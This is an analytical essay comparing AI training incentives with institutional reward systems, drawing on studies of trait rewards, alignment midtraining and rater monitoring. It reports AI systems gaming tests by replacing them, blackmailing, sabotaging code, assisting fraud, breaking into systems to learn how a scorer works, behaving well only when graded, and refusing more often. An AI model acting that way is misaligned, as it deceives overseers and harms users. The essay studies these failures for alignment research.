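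Declaring the desired traits in a specification can resolve the kind of ambiguity that made the divisor problems teach sycophancy. A model that has only seen the assistant refuse to help someone poison a neighbour might learn to refuse all questions about poison, including a parent's question about household chemicals, or it might learn to refuse only requests from people who want to hurt somebody. A specification can state which rule the developer means. Jagadeesh and colleagues note that the method improved behaviour in safety situations unlike those in training.

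Deliberative alignment uses the declaration in the prompts, in the examples and in the scores, so a successful result can't show which of these uses made the difference. A developer may not care as long as the method works, but knowing which one mattered becomes important when the scores for some other task, such as passing a coding test, favour behaviour that the specification forbids.

### Rewarding fifteen declared traits

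In June 2026, Jagadeesh and colleagues at OpenAI reported the results of rewarding desirable traits directly. They described 15 traits, based on recurring concerns in AI alignment research. These included truthfulness, applying the same standards to everyone, planning with possible harms in mind, and corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown by people. A language model combined each description with one of 12 subject areas, such as health, law or engineering, to write realistic, difficult conversations.

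Each conversation had its own rubric. In one, a user is drafting a blog post about turmeric for Crohn's disease and can't find a clinical trial the assistant cited earlier. The rubric rewards an answer that clearly withdraws the claim, avoids inventing new citations, and offers only what the user can check.

The researchers trained two models from the same starting point with the same amount of computing. One received OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning tasks. For the other, they replaced 5% of that mixture with the new conversations. On fresh conversations that tested seven of the traits, the standard model scored 0.406 and the trait-trained model scored 0.607.

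Unsurprisingly, rewarding a trait increased it on similar prompts. The more interesting results come from 53 other evaluations, on topics such as deception, cheating on coding tests and the quality of medical advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44 of them, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. After correction for the many comparisons, 30 of the gains and three declines were statistically significant.

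A model trained only on the health conversations provides the clearest evidence that the traits spread. It did better than the standard model on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health, with an average gain of 11.3 points across all 19. Fourteen of the gains and one decline were significant. One evaluation uses impossible coding tasks, so a program can pass the tests only by cheating. The health-trained model scored 0.400 and the standard model 0.136, where higher means less cheating. In the other direction, training without any health or science conversations improved the model's answers about health.

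### What the trait study can separate

The developer had both declared and rewarded these traits, so the main comparison can't isolate the effect of declaring them. In a control that comes closer to doing so, the researchers trained another model on the same conversations but scored its responses for general helpfulness and instruction-following. That model showed no significant gain on any of ten representative evaluations, whereas the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven.

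The trait descriptions had shaped the conversations in both cases, so writing prompts around the desired traits was not enough; the scores had to favour those traits too. But the control doesn't test whether explaining the traits to the model would have added something. OpenAI says in a blog post about the study that the experiments involved no earlier training on documents written to bring out the desired behaviour. The declared traits influenced training through the prompts and rubrics, and the model may never have seen a list of the traits.

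The results are encouraging for a developer that rewards what it declares, and they fit the weak claim well. They fit the strong claim less well, because honesty in programming increased even though no rubric in the health conversations scored it. Someone who knew only the scores could not have predicted how far the effect would reach. In the researchers' explanation, which is close to the persona account, training strengthens a general character that then affects behaviour in many areas. They also acknowledge that a test of deception and a test of cheating may both depend on the same tendency towards honesty, in which case the evaluations were closer to the training than they look.

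Some of the gain comes from caution. The trait-trained model refused 23.9% of requests on the alignment evaluations, compared with 13.2% for the standard model. In everyday conversations, refusals rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusing is sometimes the right response, especially in tests that ask for something harmful. To see whether refusals explained the results, the researchers compared answers only where neither model had refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 0.110 on a scale from 0 to 1.

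However, seven of those 20 evaluations measure traits that the rubrics rewarded. Without them, the average gain is about 0.061, and the scores for scheming and deceptive reasoning hardly change. So the benefit isn't limited to refusals, but it is smaller and less even than the headline figures suggest.

OpenAI chose the traits, trained the models and ran the tests, many of which outsiders can't repeat. The gains were smaller on the 16 evaluations that used data from real use of its products, at 3.6 points on average, though the trait-trained model did better on 14 of them. Those better results make it less likely that the model had merely learned to recognise artificial tests and behave well in them, but the researchers don't rule this out.

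It's also unclear how far "alignment" is a single trait. The researchers gave 33 evaluations to 13 OpenAI models and calculated how similarly each pair of evaluations ranked the models. The average correlation was 0.107, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. This is more than chance would produce, and they take it as a sign that shared tendencies affect many of the scores. But with so weak a correlation, a model's result on one evaluation is a poor guide to its result on another. Even two tests of reward hacking weren't closely correlated.

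The rewarded traits seemed fairly hard to change with a prompt. When the researchers instructed both models to give bad medical guidance, the standard model's average health score fell by 0.251 and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. An instruction to be careful and helpful improved both by about the same amount. The trait-trained model also held up better after fine-tuning on harmful medical advice, but that test compared it with a model that had not yet gone through reinforcement learning, so any reinforcement learning might have had the same effect.

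### Changing the declaration and keeping the rest of training fixed

Researchers can better test the declaration's influence by giving models different texts about desired behaviour and then training them identically. They usually supply the texts through midtraining, which continues pretraining on selected documents before fine-tuning begins. The documents look like articles, reports or stories rather than conversations with an assistant.

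*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) finds that models trained on extra text about well-behaved AI systems behaved better than models given only the usual later training. Changing only the last 10% of the base model's training produced most of the benefit.

OpenAI then tried the same documents on a model about the size of its o4-mini, with much less success. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that OpenAI trained one version on 230,000 documents about AI systems choosing the right action, another on as many about AI systems choosing the wrong one, and a third on neither. All three then went through reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the versions' scores differed in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the two versions trained on the documents scored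 about the same as each other, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three were indistinguishable.

Oddly, stories about bad AI systems helped as much as stories about good ones. OpenAI suggests that both kinds may make alignment more prominent in the model, which could then learn good behaviour more easily from later training. But the documents were fictional scenarios, not explanations of the Model Spec, so the result counts against only one kind of text and doesn't show that a declaration can't work.

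Kutasov and colleagues did use documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AI systems that follow it. Their largest set reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although none of it was aimed at blackmail. The improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training tasks rewarded harmlessness, so the scores and the constitution favoured the same behaviour. The researchers say that they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to game its tests if the training tasks encourage it, and that developers still need a way to make rewards consistent with the constitution.

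### When examples contradict the declaration

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested what happens when later training conflicts with the documents. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. One set of documents described dispatchers that follow a charter with rules about qualifications and giving everyone a fair turn, while another described dispatchers that choose the cheapest crew.

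After midtraining, the researchers fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples gave no evidence of which motive to adopt. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model midtrained on documents about the charter followed it 90% of the time, and the model midtrained on documents about profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time. The fine-tuning was identical, so the difference came from the documents. This is direct evidence that declaring a trait can determine which one a model adopts when the rest of the training doesn't.

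The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases that contradicted the documents. The first model followed the charter only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew only 46% of the time. The first model also became more sensitive to price, abandoning the charter more readily as following it became more expensive.

The contradictory examples, though only 2% of the total, could outweigh 190 million tokens of midtraining because they were the only examples that carried any information about the motive. Bayes' rule shows roughly why. Suppose that after midtraining there is a 99% chance that the dispatcher follows the charter. An example in which both motives lead to the same choice leaves that chance at 99%, however often it is repeated. Suppose also that, when the motives conflict, a profit-seeking dispatcher picks the cheaper crew 95% of the time and a charter-following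 one 5% of the time. Each example of the cheaper choice then divides the odds in favour of the charter by 19. The chance falls to about 84% after one such example, 22% after two and 1% after three. Real training moves more slowly, as the 164 examples suggest, but the proportion of contradictory examples still isn't a good measure of their influence.

This result is worrying for developers. Suppose a company trains its model on documents about candour and then rewards agreement in a small share of conversations. If those are the only conversations in which candour and agreement conflict, they could affect the model's behaviour more than all the documents do.

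Most of the experiment used imitation, but Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with a different model from Google's Gemma family. The tasks again rewarded both motives equally. With fine-tuning on examples, the documents had increased charter-following by 34 percentage points relative to a control model. With reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheaper crew, possibly because finding the lowest price was easier to learn than applying the charter's rules.

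The declaration was also meant to cover rules that the examples left out. Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in the fine-tuning examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those two clauses 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them. A smaller Gemma model followed them 37% of the time with the documents and 26% without. When the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models, so part of the apparent learning from stated rules was learning from examples of them.

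Results were more discouraging in a second setting, which used an invented programming language called Python 4. Fine-tuning taught the models the rules shown in its examples, but they followed the other rules from the documents less often than before. The researchers used few model families and generally ran each condition once. They also expect the leading developers to have better methods than the published ones, so their results may not apply to commercial models.

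The experiments disagree less than they seem to. Anthropic's documents had a lasting effect when later rewards supported the same values, whereas a few contradictory examples overcame the charter. OpenAI's reinforcement learning didn't address the behaviour its documents described, and most of the documents' effect faded. Declaring a trait in training text seems to help most where later training agrees with it or leaves the matter open. Nobody has yet published a test of whether a large commercial model would keep a trait it learned from such documents while a grader steadily penalised that trait.

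### How closely released models follow their specifications

The experiments above show what a declaration could do, but there is little public evidence about whether released models have the declared traits. Guo and Wolfe's tests of compliance with the Model Spec come from OpenAI itself. A copy of the instructions for running them, *model spec evals*, includes a sample result for GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. It complied in about 62% of 587 cases, but in only 39% of those in the section on doing its best work. The sample is meant to illustrate the software's output, not to assess the model carefully, and the model is too old to represent current ones.

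Newer OpenAI models score higher on the traits that Jagadeesh and colleagues tested, with gains from o3 to GPT-5 Thinking and again to GPT-5.5 Thinking. The researchers still list corrigibility and openness about assumptions and uncertainty as relative weaknesses of recent models. Trait scores and Model Spec compliance ranked OpenAI's models in a similar order, with a correlation of 0.76, although the trait scores don't measure compliance.

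Researchers also test for particular failures. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes models from the leading developers that sabotaged code or assisted fraud while acting as autonomous agents. It's hard to imagine a developer's declaration that would permit this. But researchers chose these cases because something went wrong in them, so the cases can't show how often models depart from their specifications in ordinary use.

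In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Alan Chan of GovAI, a research organisation, argues that developers who publish a specification should also describe how they get their models to follow it and report how far the models do. Such reports would also help show whether training selects for the declared traits or the rewarded ones, particularly if they gave results for each trait. If a developer found that its model complied well on tone but poorly on candour, for example, it would know to check whether a grader was favouring something other than candour.

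### Self-description and behaviour

The charter experiment strongly suggests that asking a model about its traits is not a reliable way to check for the declared ones. The model that followed the charter 90% of the time and the one that followed it 13% of the time gave very similar answers in conversation. Both knew the clauses, and both claimed about equally often to prefer following rules to making a profit. In the reinforcement learning version, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheaper crew. Baines and colleagues couldn't tell whether it had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

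They compare this with another 2026 experiment, in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude Opus to seek reward. That model took destructive actions to obtain reward but looked the same as the ordinary model in conversational tests.

Anthropic's work on the constitution found more favourable results. Kutasov and colleagues compared many experimental models and found that those with better answers to open questions about their values also resorted to blackmail less often. Models that knew the constitution better also behaved better, and they had not just memorised the text.

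Training may explain the difference. Nothing in Anthropic's experiments taught the models to act against the constitution, so their answers and their actions had the same source. In the charter experiment, the contradictory examples changed which crew the model chose but not what it knew about the charter. If that explanation is right, self-descriptions are least reliable when the scores have favoured something other than the declared trait, which is when a developer would most want to rely on them.

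Even the better-behaved models gave different answers when Kutasov and colleagues asked the same questions as "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". The difference remained after further training on answers in line with the constitution, and it also appeared in Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers take this as a sign that the model still doesn't fully identify with the character the constitution describes. Similarly, in a test scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

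## How far does the comparison with institutions hold?

The model that learned to choose the cheapest crew could still recite the charter it was breaking. Something similar happens in workplaces, where staff know the official goal but act on the one that affects their pay. What we know about institutions may only partly apply to AI training, because people follow institutional rewards for several reasons, and only some of those reasons have a counterpart in a model.

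### Two of Kerr's cases

One of Kerr's cases is the health claims division of a large American insurance company. The company wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, and measured accuracy by counting returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers usually objected only when they were paid too little. Doctors' statements often left it unclear which of two operations they had performed, and writing to ask would have hurt the division's record for paying claims within two days. New employees soon learned the informal rule "When in doubt, pay it out!"

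The company's annual pay rises made matters worse. An outstanding worker got 5%, an ordinary one 4%, and one guilty of gross negligence 3%. Anyone absent three times in six months lost the whole rise. Outstanding work therefore earned one percentage point more than ordinary work, while a third absence cost four or five. The company got good attendance, but the rule counted absences, not days, so a worker already on a second absence could avoid a third by staying off sick until the first was more than six months old.

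The other case comes from Broward County in Florida, where three court-appointed experts examined elderly or disabled people to decide whether they could manage their own affairs. Psychiatrists received $325 for finding a person incapacitated and $125 for finding them competent. The person's court-appointed lawyer received $325 if the person was found incapacitated and $175 if not. Of 598 cases begun and completed in 1993, 570 ended in a finding of incapacity.

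The 95% rate is weaker evidence than it looks, because Kerr gives no rate for a county that pays the same fee for either verdict, and most people who reach such a hearing may really be incapacitated. The fees are clearly a bad idea, but we don't know how many verdicts they changed.

### A worker with one measured task

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explain mathematically why rewards like the insurance company's go wrong. In their model, a worker divides time between a task the employer can measure and one it can't. For example, a homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes a renovation on time, but not whether the builder is careful and gives good advice. Most earlier models assume that people dislike all work, but in this one the builder is content to work up to a certain number of hours for a fixed wage, and will divide them however the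 homeowner asks.

Suppose that limit is 40 hours a week, and the job's value to the homeowner is √(m × u), where m and u are the hours spent on measured and unmeasured work. For a fixed wage, the homeowner can ask for 20 hours of each and get a value of 20. Now the homeowner adds a bonus of 1 for every measured hour. The builder's cost of working t hours in total is (t − 40)²/20, in the same units as the bonus.

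The builder now gives up a bonus with every hour of unmeasured work, and so stops doing it. Measured hours rise until the burden of one more hour equals the bonus for it, which happens at 50 hours. The builder works 25% longer than before, but the value of the job is √(50 × 0) = 0.

Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that in this setting a fixed wage is better than any pay that rises or falls in proportion to the measured result. The proof needs strong assumptions: the job is worthless if the builder neglects the unmeasured part, and an hour of either kind of work is equally tiring. They also give a formula for less extreme cases. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best bonus for a unit of measured effort is

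B₁ − dB₂

where B₁ and B₂ are the values of one more unit of measured and unmeasured effort, and d is how far unmeasured effort falls when measured effort rises by one unit. If B₁ is 3, B₂ is 2 and d is 0.5, the best bonus is 2. If measured work displaces unmeasured work hour for hour, the best bonus falls to 1. But d can also be negative. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach pupils to think, with d at −0.5, the best bonus is 4, more than the measured work is worth by itself.

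In AI training, the closest equivalent of d is whether high-scoring responses tend to have the unscored trait. The underlying cause is different, though. The builder neglects unmeasured work because hours are limited, whereas a model can be both accurate and candid in the same response. So the builder's case gives no general reason to expect unscored traits to disappear.

Fast-food restaurants fit the model quite well. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchisees, who own their restaurants, paid the parent company at most 10% of sales, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. On their account, a strong sales bonus would lead a salaried manager to neglect the long-term value of a restaurant that belongs to someone else. However, people who buy a franchise may differ from people who take a salaried job, so the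 comparison can't separate the effect of the incentive from the effect of those differences.

### Evidence from schools and science

In the 1970s, the American psychologist Donald Campbell argued that the more people rely on a number for social decisions, the greater the pressure to corrupt it, and the more likely it is to distort the process it was meant to monitor. Campbell's law is close to Goodhart's law, but adds that the damage reaches the activity as well as the measure. He thought test scores, for example, could be informative about schools where teachers aimed at general competence, but would lose much of that value once the scores became the goal.

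In 1989 a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, was caught giving her geography pupils the answers to a statewide test to improve her performance rating, a case that Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt measured how common such cheating was in Chicago's public schools by looking for classrooms with unexpected swings in test scores and suspicious patterns in pupils' answers. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4 to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that the rate responded strongly to fairly small changes in incentives.

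This is much better evidence than Kerr's anecdotes because it shows that cheating changed with the incentive. It also counts against a strong claim about people, since most classrooms showed no sign of serious cheating. However, the estimate is a minimum, and the method couldn't detect a teacher who merely spent all year practising for the test.

Rewards can also change an institution when nobody responds to them. In *The natural selection of bad science* (2016), Paul Smaldino and Richard McElreath simulated competing laboratories that differ in how carefully they work. Careless laboratories test more ideas and get more false positives, so they publish more. Other laboratories copy the methods of those that publish most, and students from the top publishers are more likely to start laboratories of their own. Methods got steadily worse, although no simulated scientist cheated or thought about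 incentives. Repeating other laboratories' studies slowed the decline but did not stop it.

If 20% of laboratories are careless and each leaves twice as many successors as a careful one, the careless share rises to 33% after one generation, 50% after two and 67% after three. The simulation shows that selection alone could spoil a field's methods. It can't show that this has happened in any real field, because some researchers also know that small, quick studies are easier to publish and may choose them for that reason.

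### Choosing, motivating and socialising

These cases involve different processes, which institutions usually mix.

| Process | What changes | Example in an institution | Nearest counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing people | Who does the work | Laboratories that publish more leave more successors | Deciding which trained model to release |
| Motivating people | What the same person does while the reward lasts | Teachers cheat when test results matter more to them | A model that knows about a score and acts to raise it |
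| Socialising people | What a person regards as normal or right | New claims staff learn to pay when in doubt | Training on example answers or on documents such as a constitution |

Reinforcement learning doesn't fit any row exactly. It favours some responses over others, much as an employer favours some candidates, but it also changes the system it trains, as socialisation changes a person. The closest human process is probably gradually forming a habit through feedback.

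Most of the evidence from Kerr and the economists concerns motivation, which a model may lack. Smaldino and McElreath's simulation is closer to training because rewarded methods can spread without its laboratories knowing or wanting anything. The equations that describe evolution also describe this spread. But institutions, unlike evolution, have people who declare one goal while rewarding another.

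### Rewriting a system instead of choosing a person

An employer who promotes agreeable people has to find them first, and many of them will have formed their characters long before they applied. Everyone else stays as they were. Training can change a single model, giving it more of a trait than any candidate had at the start, which strengthens the claim about AI. But the starting model is still a little like a recruit with a formed character, because a reward can do little to reinforce behaviour that the model never tries.

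Training also gives a reward far more chances to have an effect. An employee appraised once a year gets perhaps forty appraisals in a career, and luck, budgets and office politics influence each one. The coding runs that taught Qwen3-4B to replace its tests scored 256 responses at every step, or about 51,000 in 200 steps.

This matters most for slight preferences. In the comparisons Anthropic collected from crowd workers, the strongest traits raised a response's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. If agreeable employees had the same advantage in contests for promotion, an agreeable employee would win most of five independent contests only about 61% of the time, and colleagues might never notice a pattern. Over a thousand contests, the figure is above 99.9%. A bias too small to shape one person's career can therefore reliably shape a model, which again strengthens the claim.

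When a company announces a bonus, employees can immediately work out how to collect it. A model that has no representation of its reward has to produce the rewarded behaviour by chance before training can reinforce it. This weakens the claim for rare and elaborate kinds of gaming, which a person would find by thinking but a model might not find at all.

But knowing about the reward also lets people comply without changing. Kerr wrote that organisms do the rewarded things or at least pretend to. A psychiatrist in Broward County might return different verdicts as soon as the county made the fees equal. In contrast, a trained model's parameters stay the same when the developer stops scoring it, so its behaviour continues until further training or an instruction changes it. The institutional evidence may therefore understate the effect of rewards on a model's lasting traits, because much of it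 records behaviour that people would drop once the money stopped.

### Outside lives and the wish for approval

Workers have families, friends, professional standards and sometimes other job offers. A claims clerk who hated overpaying could refuse, complain or resign. Holmstrom and Milgrom include workers' outside interests in their economic analysis of jobs. They predict that employers will restrict private business at work most severely where performance is hard to measure, because workers in those jobs, such as bureaucrats on fixed wages, lack the incentive to focus on their work that commission gives a salesperson.

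Unlike a worker, a model in training can't leave for another employer, and nothing outside the training run compensates for a response that loses points. This strengthens the claim that training selects for the traits raters reward. The nearest substitute for a worker's conscience is whatever the model learned from pretraining and example answers. Developers can protect some of that by penalising large departures from the starting model, but unlike a worker's conscience, this protection exists only if they choose to provide it.

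Resignations also affect the institution. If the clerks who object to overpaying leave, those who remain mind it less, and the rewarded behaviour becomes more common even if no individual changes. The freedom to leave therefore protects the clerk more than it protects the declared goal.

People also have a motive for good behaviour that institutions seldom reward. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who expects powerful future AI systems to be ruthless by default, argues in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* that the human brain generates a reward when other people seem pleased with us and a penalty when they seem displeased. These signals also arise when we are alone and imagine what a friend or someone we admire would think, which is why people take pride in following rules when nobody is watching.

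Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button when they notice it has followed a rule. He expects the robot to acquire something more like a desire to be noticed following the rules, along with a willingness to deceive, rather than to value rule-following itself. In his view, this is because the robot's reward signal responds only to what the owner sees, whereas a human's responds to the person's own thoughts and plans.

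If he is right, a declaration works on people partly because they want to be the kind of person others would admire for living up to it. An AI system trained only by external rewards would lack that motive, so the claim that it acquires the traits that are rewarded would be stronger for it than for an employee. But his account is a hypothesis about the brain, and Turner's analysis of reinforcement learning gives reason to doubt that the robot would necessarily come to want its owner's attention.

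Language models complicate the contrast because they learn from human writing. Byrnes grants that they show some of the behaviour typical of a drive for approval, because so much of what they do comes from imitating people. Pessimists reply that this behaviour is fake or brittle and will break down in more capable models. Byrnes takes no side, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI. For present models, this difference weakens the claim somewhat, because norms learned from human text could support a declared trait that no grader rewards.

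The drive for approval can lead to bad conduct as well as good. The same essay lists credit-seeking, blame-avoidance and status-seeking among the drive's effects. Employees agree with the boss partly because being liked is pleasant, and a model that imitates people could pick up that habit along with pride in following rules.

### Spreading a trait and undoing it

An employer can limit a bad incentive to one job. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, and offering strong incentives only to the first. A school, for example, could have one teacher drill the basic skills that appear on tests and another teach pupils to think. A test bonus for the first teacher then wouldn't draw effort away from the second teacher's work.

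Keeping jobs separate is harder inside one model, because every task uses the same parameters. OpenAI applied its Nerdy reward only to conversations with the Nerdy personality, but creature words still spread to other conversations. The developer could train separate models for separate jobs, which would be closer to hiring two teachers, but a company that sells one general assistant would lose much of the benefit.

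Sharing parameters makes a reward's effects wider and harder to predict. This weakens the strong claim that a model acquires exactly the rewarded traits, but strengthens the more general worry that a careless reward does damage. The wider effects can also help the developer. OpenAI's model trained on health conversations became more honest at programming, whereas teaching a hospital's nurses candour doesn't improve its accountants.

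Developers also have more control over models than any employer has over staff. Researchers can train two copies of a model on the same problems, one with a loophole and one without, and attribute the difference to the loophole, whereas Chicago couldn't run the same school year both with and without high stakes. Researchers can also look for patterns in a model's internal activity and try many ways of removing a fault. When GPT-4o became too flattering, OpenAI restored the previous version in about a day.

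A developer can notice an unwanted trait and discard the model that has it. This weakens the claim as a prediction about the models people use, but not as an account of what happens during training. Discarding models also helps only if the developer tests for the right trait, and OpenAI's required tests for GPT-4o did not cover it.

### Where the comparison is closer than it seems

Critics of the comparison fairly object that employees understand their incentives while a model in training just gets updated, but this applies more to a simple game-playing agent than to a language model. A language model has read a great deal about tests, grades and corporate incentives, and often about what AI developers want, and its prompt may describe the scoring. GPT-4o-mini frequently discussed the tests it had to pass when reasoning about coding problems, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face in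 July 2026 seem to have done so mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

A model that recognises when it is being graded can do what is rewarded, as Kerr's employees do, and behave differently at other times. Restaurants may likewise be cleaner on the day of an inspection than on other days. If training rewards candour only in situations the model can identify as graded, a model that is always candid and one that is candid only when graded will earn the same score, and the developer's own tests may not tell them apart. Rerunning and inspecting a model would then be less useful, because the results would describe how it behaves under inspection.

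The comparison is strongest when it concerns the people who set the rewards, since that needs no assumption about the model. Kerr suggests that managers may reward the wrong thing because they are fascinated by simple numerical standards, or because they give too much weight to behaviour that is easy to see. Sometimes they are hypocritical and already have the behaviour they claim not to want. His example of hypocrisy is American judges who campaign on being tough on crime but receive much of their funding from defence lawyers.

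A developer can make each of these mistakes. It may prefer a coding test to a judgement of the code's quality, or reward a friendly tone because raters notice it sooner than an error. It may also say it opposes flattery while benefiting from the extra use that flattery brings. If Boettger and Greer are right that such contradictions can be deliberate, outsiders can't assume that every mismatch between declared and rewarded traits is an accident.

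### Raters are workers too

Many of the scores used in training come, directly or through a reward model, from paid raters, who face the choice between measured and unmeasured work in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. Suppose a labelling firm pays 50 cents for each comparison. A rater who goes by first impressions takes two minutes and earns $15 an hour. A rater who checks the facts takes ten minutes and earns $3 an hour. The firm can count comparisons far more easily than it can tell whether anyone checked the facts, so the institutional problem arises among the raters, before the model receives their scores.

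Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, study how a company could monitor and pay such raters. They assume that a rater judges some fraction of comparisons carefully and chooses at random in the rest. To estimate that fraction, a company usually has an expert judge a sample of the same pairs and checks how often the expert and the rater agree.

Comparing a rater's choices with an expert's is a weak test of how careful the rater is, because careful people also disagree about which response is better. Suppose that on every pair, a careful rater and the expert each independently pick the first response with probability 70%. They agree only 58% of the time. If a rater chooses at random when careless, one who is careful 95% of the time agrees with the expert on 57.6% of pairs, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 56.4%. Detecting that gap of 1.2 percentage points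 takes a great many checks.

Liu and colleagues calculated how many checks per rater real preference data would require to make a wrong verdict reasonably unlikely. Three of the four datasets required between 100 and 500, and this was an optimistic estimate. The fourth, where one response was usually clearly better, required far fewer. If a rater produces 1,000 comparisons a week and the company assesses everyone weekly, the expert would have to redo a large part of the work. The company could instead have experts make all the comparisons, but it would then need a way to check the experts.

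Their alternative is to show each rater some pairs twice, without using an expert. A rater's two choices match half the time when the rater is careless and nearly always when the rater is careful. If careful raters contradict themselves on only 1% of repeated pairs, the rater who is careful 95% of the time matches on 96.6% of them, and the one who is careful 80% of the time matches on 89.2%. The gap is now about seven points, so many fewer checks are needed.

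The researchers then consider how a company might base raters' pay on the results. It could pay a fixed bonus to anyone who passes a threshold, or make pay rise steadily with the share of checks passed. Both schemes fall short of an ideal in which the company can see exactly how careful the rater is, because raters dislike risk and must be compensated for the luck involved in any test. With n checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and 1/n under steady pay, and no scheme can make it shrink faster than 1/n. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the shortfall about 14-fold under the bonus and 100-fold under steady pay.

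These results come from a model of raters, which the researchers illustrated with simulations and existing preference data, not by paying people in different ways. The results depend heavily on the assumption that careless raters guess at random. A rater in a hurry could instead always choose the longer answer, or the one that agrees with the user, and would pass the consistency test perfectly by making the same choice whenever a pair was repeated. Random guesses mostly cancel out in a reward model, but a shortcut that many raters share does not. A company that paid for consistency alone would therefore discourage guessing and pay raters for taking shortcuts, which do more harm.

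Liu and colleagues also mention the older method of planting questions with known answers among the real ones. This would catch a rater who always favours agreement, provided the user is wrong in some of the planted questions. But it works best for questions of fact, and a company has no known answer to plant when raters judge which response is kinder.

### Alignment as the design of incentives

If training is so similar to institutions, perhaps developers should borrow institutional remedies too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's work on incomplete contracts suggests this approach. A more ambitious proposal is that moral character is itself a product of social pressure, so alignment mainly requires setting up the right pressures. In one version, a model that solves problems trains together with another that audits its answers, and an algorithm searches for the rewards that produce the best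 results.

The proposal draws on the economist Gary Becker, who in 1968 described a would-be criminal as weighing the gain from a crime against the chance and severity of punishment. In the coding environment with the replaceable tests, a gamed response earned 3.5 points and an honest attempt about 1.55 on average, so gaming is no longer worthwhile if penalties average more than 1.95 points per gamed response. An auditor could exceed that average by catching half of the gamed responses and deducting 4 points each time, or by catching a tenth and deducting 20. The two policies would deter Becker's criminal equally well if he didn't mind risk.

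Severe penalties may not make up for rare detection when a model is being trained. A person can read the law and decide against a crime without having committed one. Unless the model anticipates penalties, it learns only from those its own responses receive, and if detection is rare, most gamed responses in any one batch will still go unpunished. Harsher penalties also can't help if the auditor keeps missing one kind of gaming, as Wong and colleagues' detectors did.

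Auditors need incentives of their own. Kerr complains that American whistleblowers could collect up to 30% of a fraud's value, with no cap, which gave them a reason to wait. A whistleblower who let a $1 million fraud grow to $3 million before reporting it could collect $900,000 instead of $300,000. An auditor model rewarded only for finding errors likewise gets no reward once the solver stops making them, so the scheme would also have to reward it for correctly passing good answers.

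As one critic has pointed out, the proposal depends most on a reliable way to check answers during training. A developer who has one can reward good outcomes without asking about character. But developers also want models to behave well where nobody can check, so they have to ask how a model will extend what it learned to new situations, which is roughly what people mean by character. A defender of incentives can reply that the two approaches are compatible, and that interaction between models is simply a useful extra source of training signal. That position is reasonable, but more modest than treating alignment as incentive design.

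The proposal also assumes that good behaviour will continue after training. A school's incentives continue from year to year, but a released model usually answers users without receiving any score. Its good behaviour then has to come from traits it acquired in training, or from a continuing wish for reward combined with a belief that someone may still be grading. Incentives would influence the second kind of model most directly, but it would also have a reason to misbehave whenever it was sure that nobody was grading. Developers would therefore be relying on a motivation they have good reason to avoid creating.

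Institutions don't rely on incentives alone either. *On the folly of hoping for A* argues that research on accounting and control came to neglect the other ways companies influence behaviour. Byrnes uses the decentralised autonomous organisation, which runs on cryptographic rules, as an example of an institution whose designers treat everyone as a potential thief. In about a decade, he says, such organisations have achieved little of note outside their own computer networks, and thieves have occasionally exploited them catastrophically. Ordinary institutions manage better because most people follow most norms without being paid to. A developer that hopes to align a model through incentives alone could not rely on such norms unless the model had already learned them from human writing or the developer's own examples.
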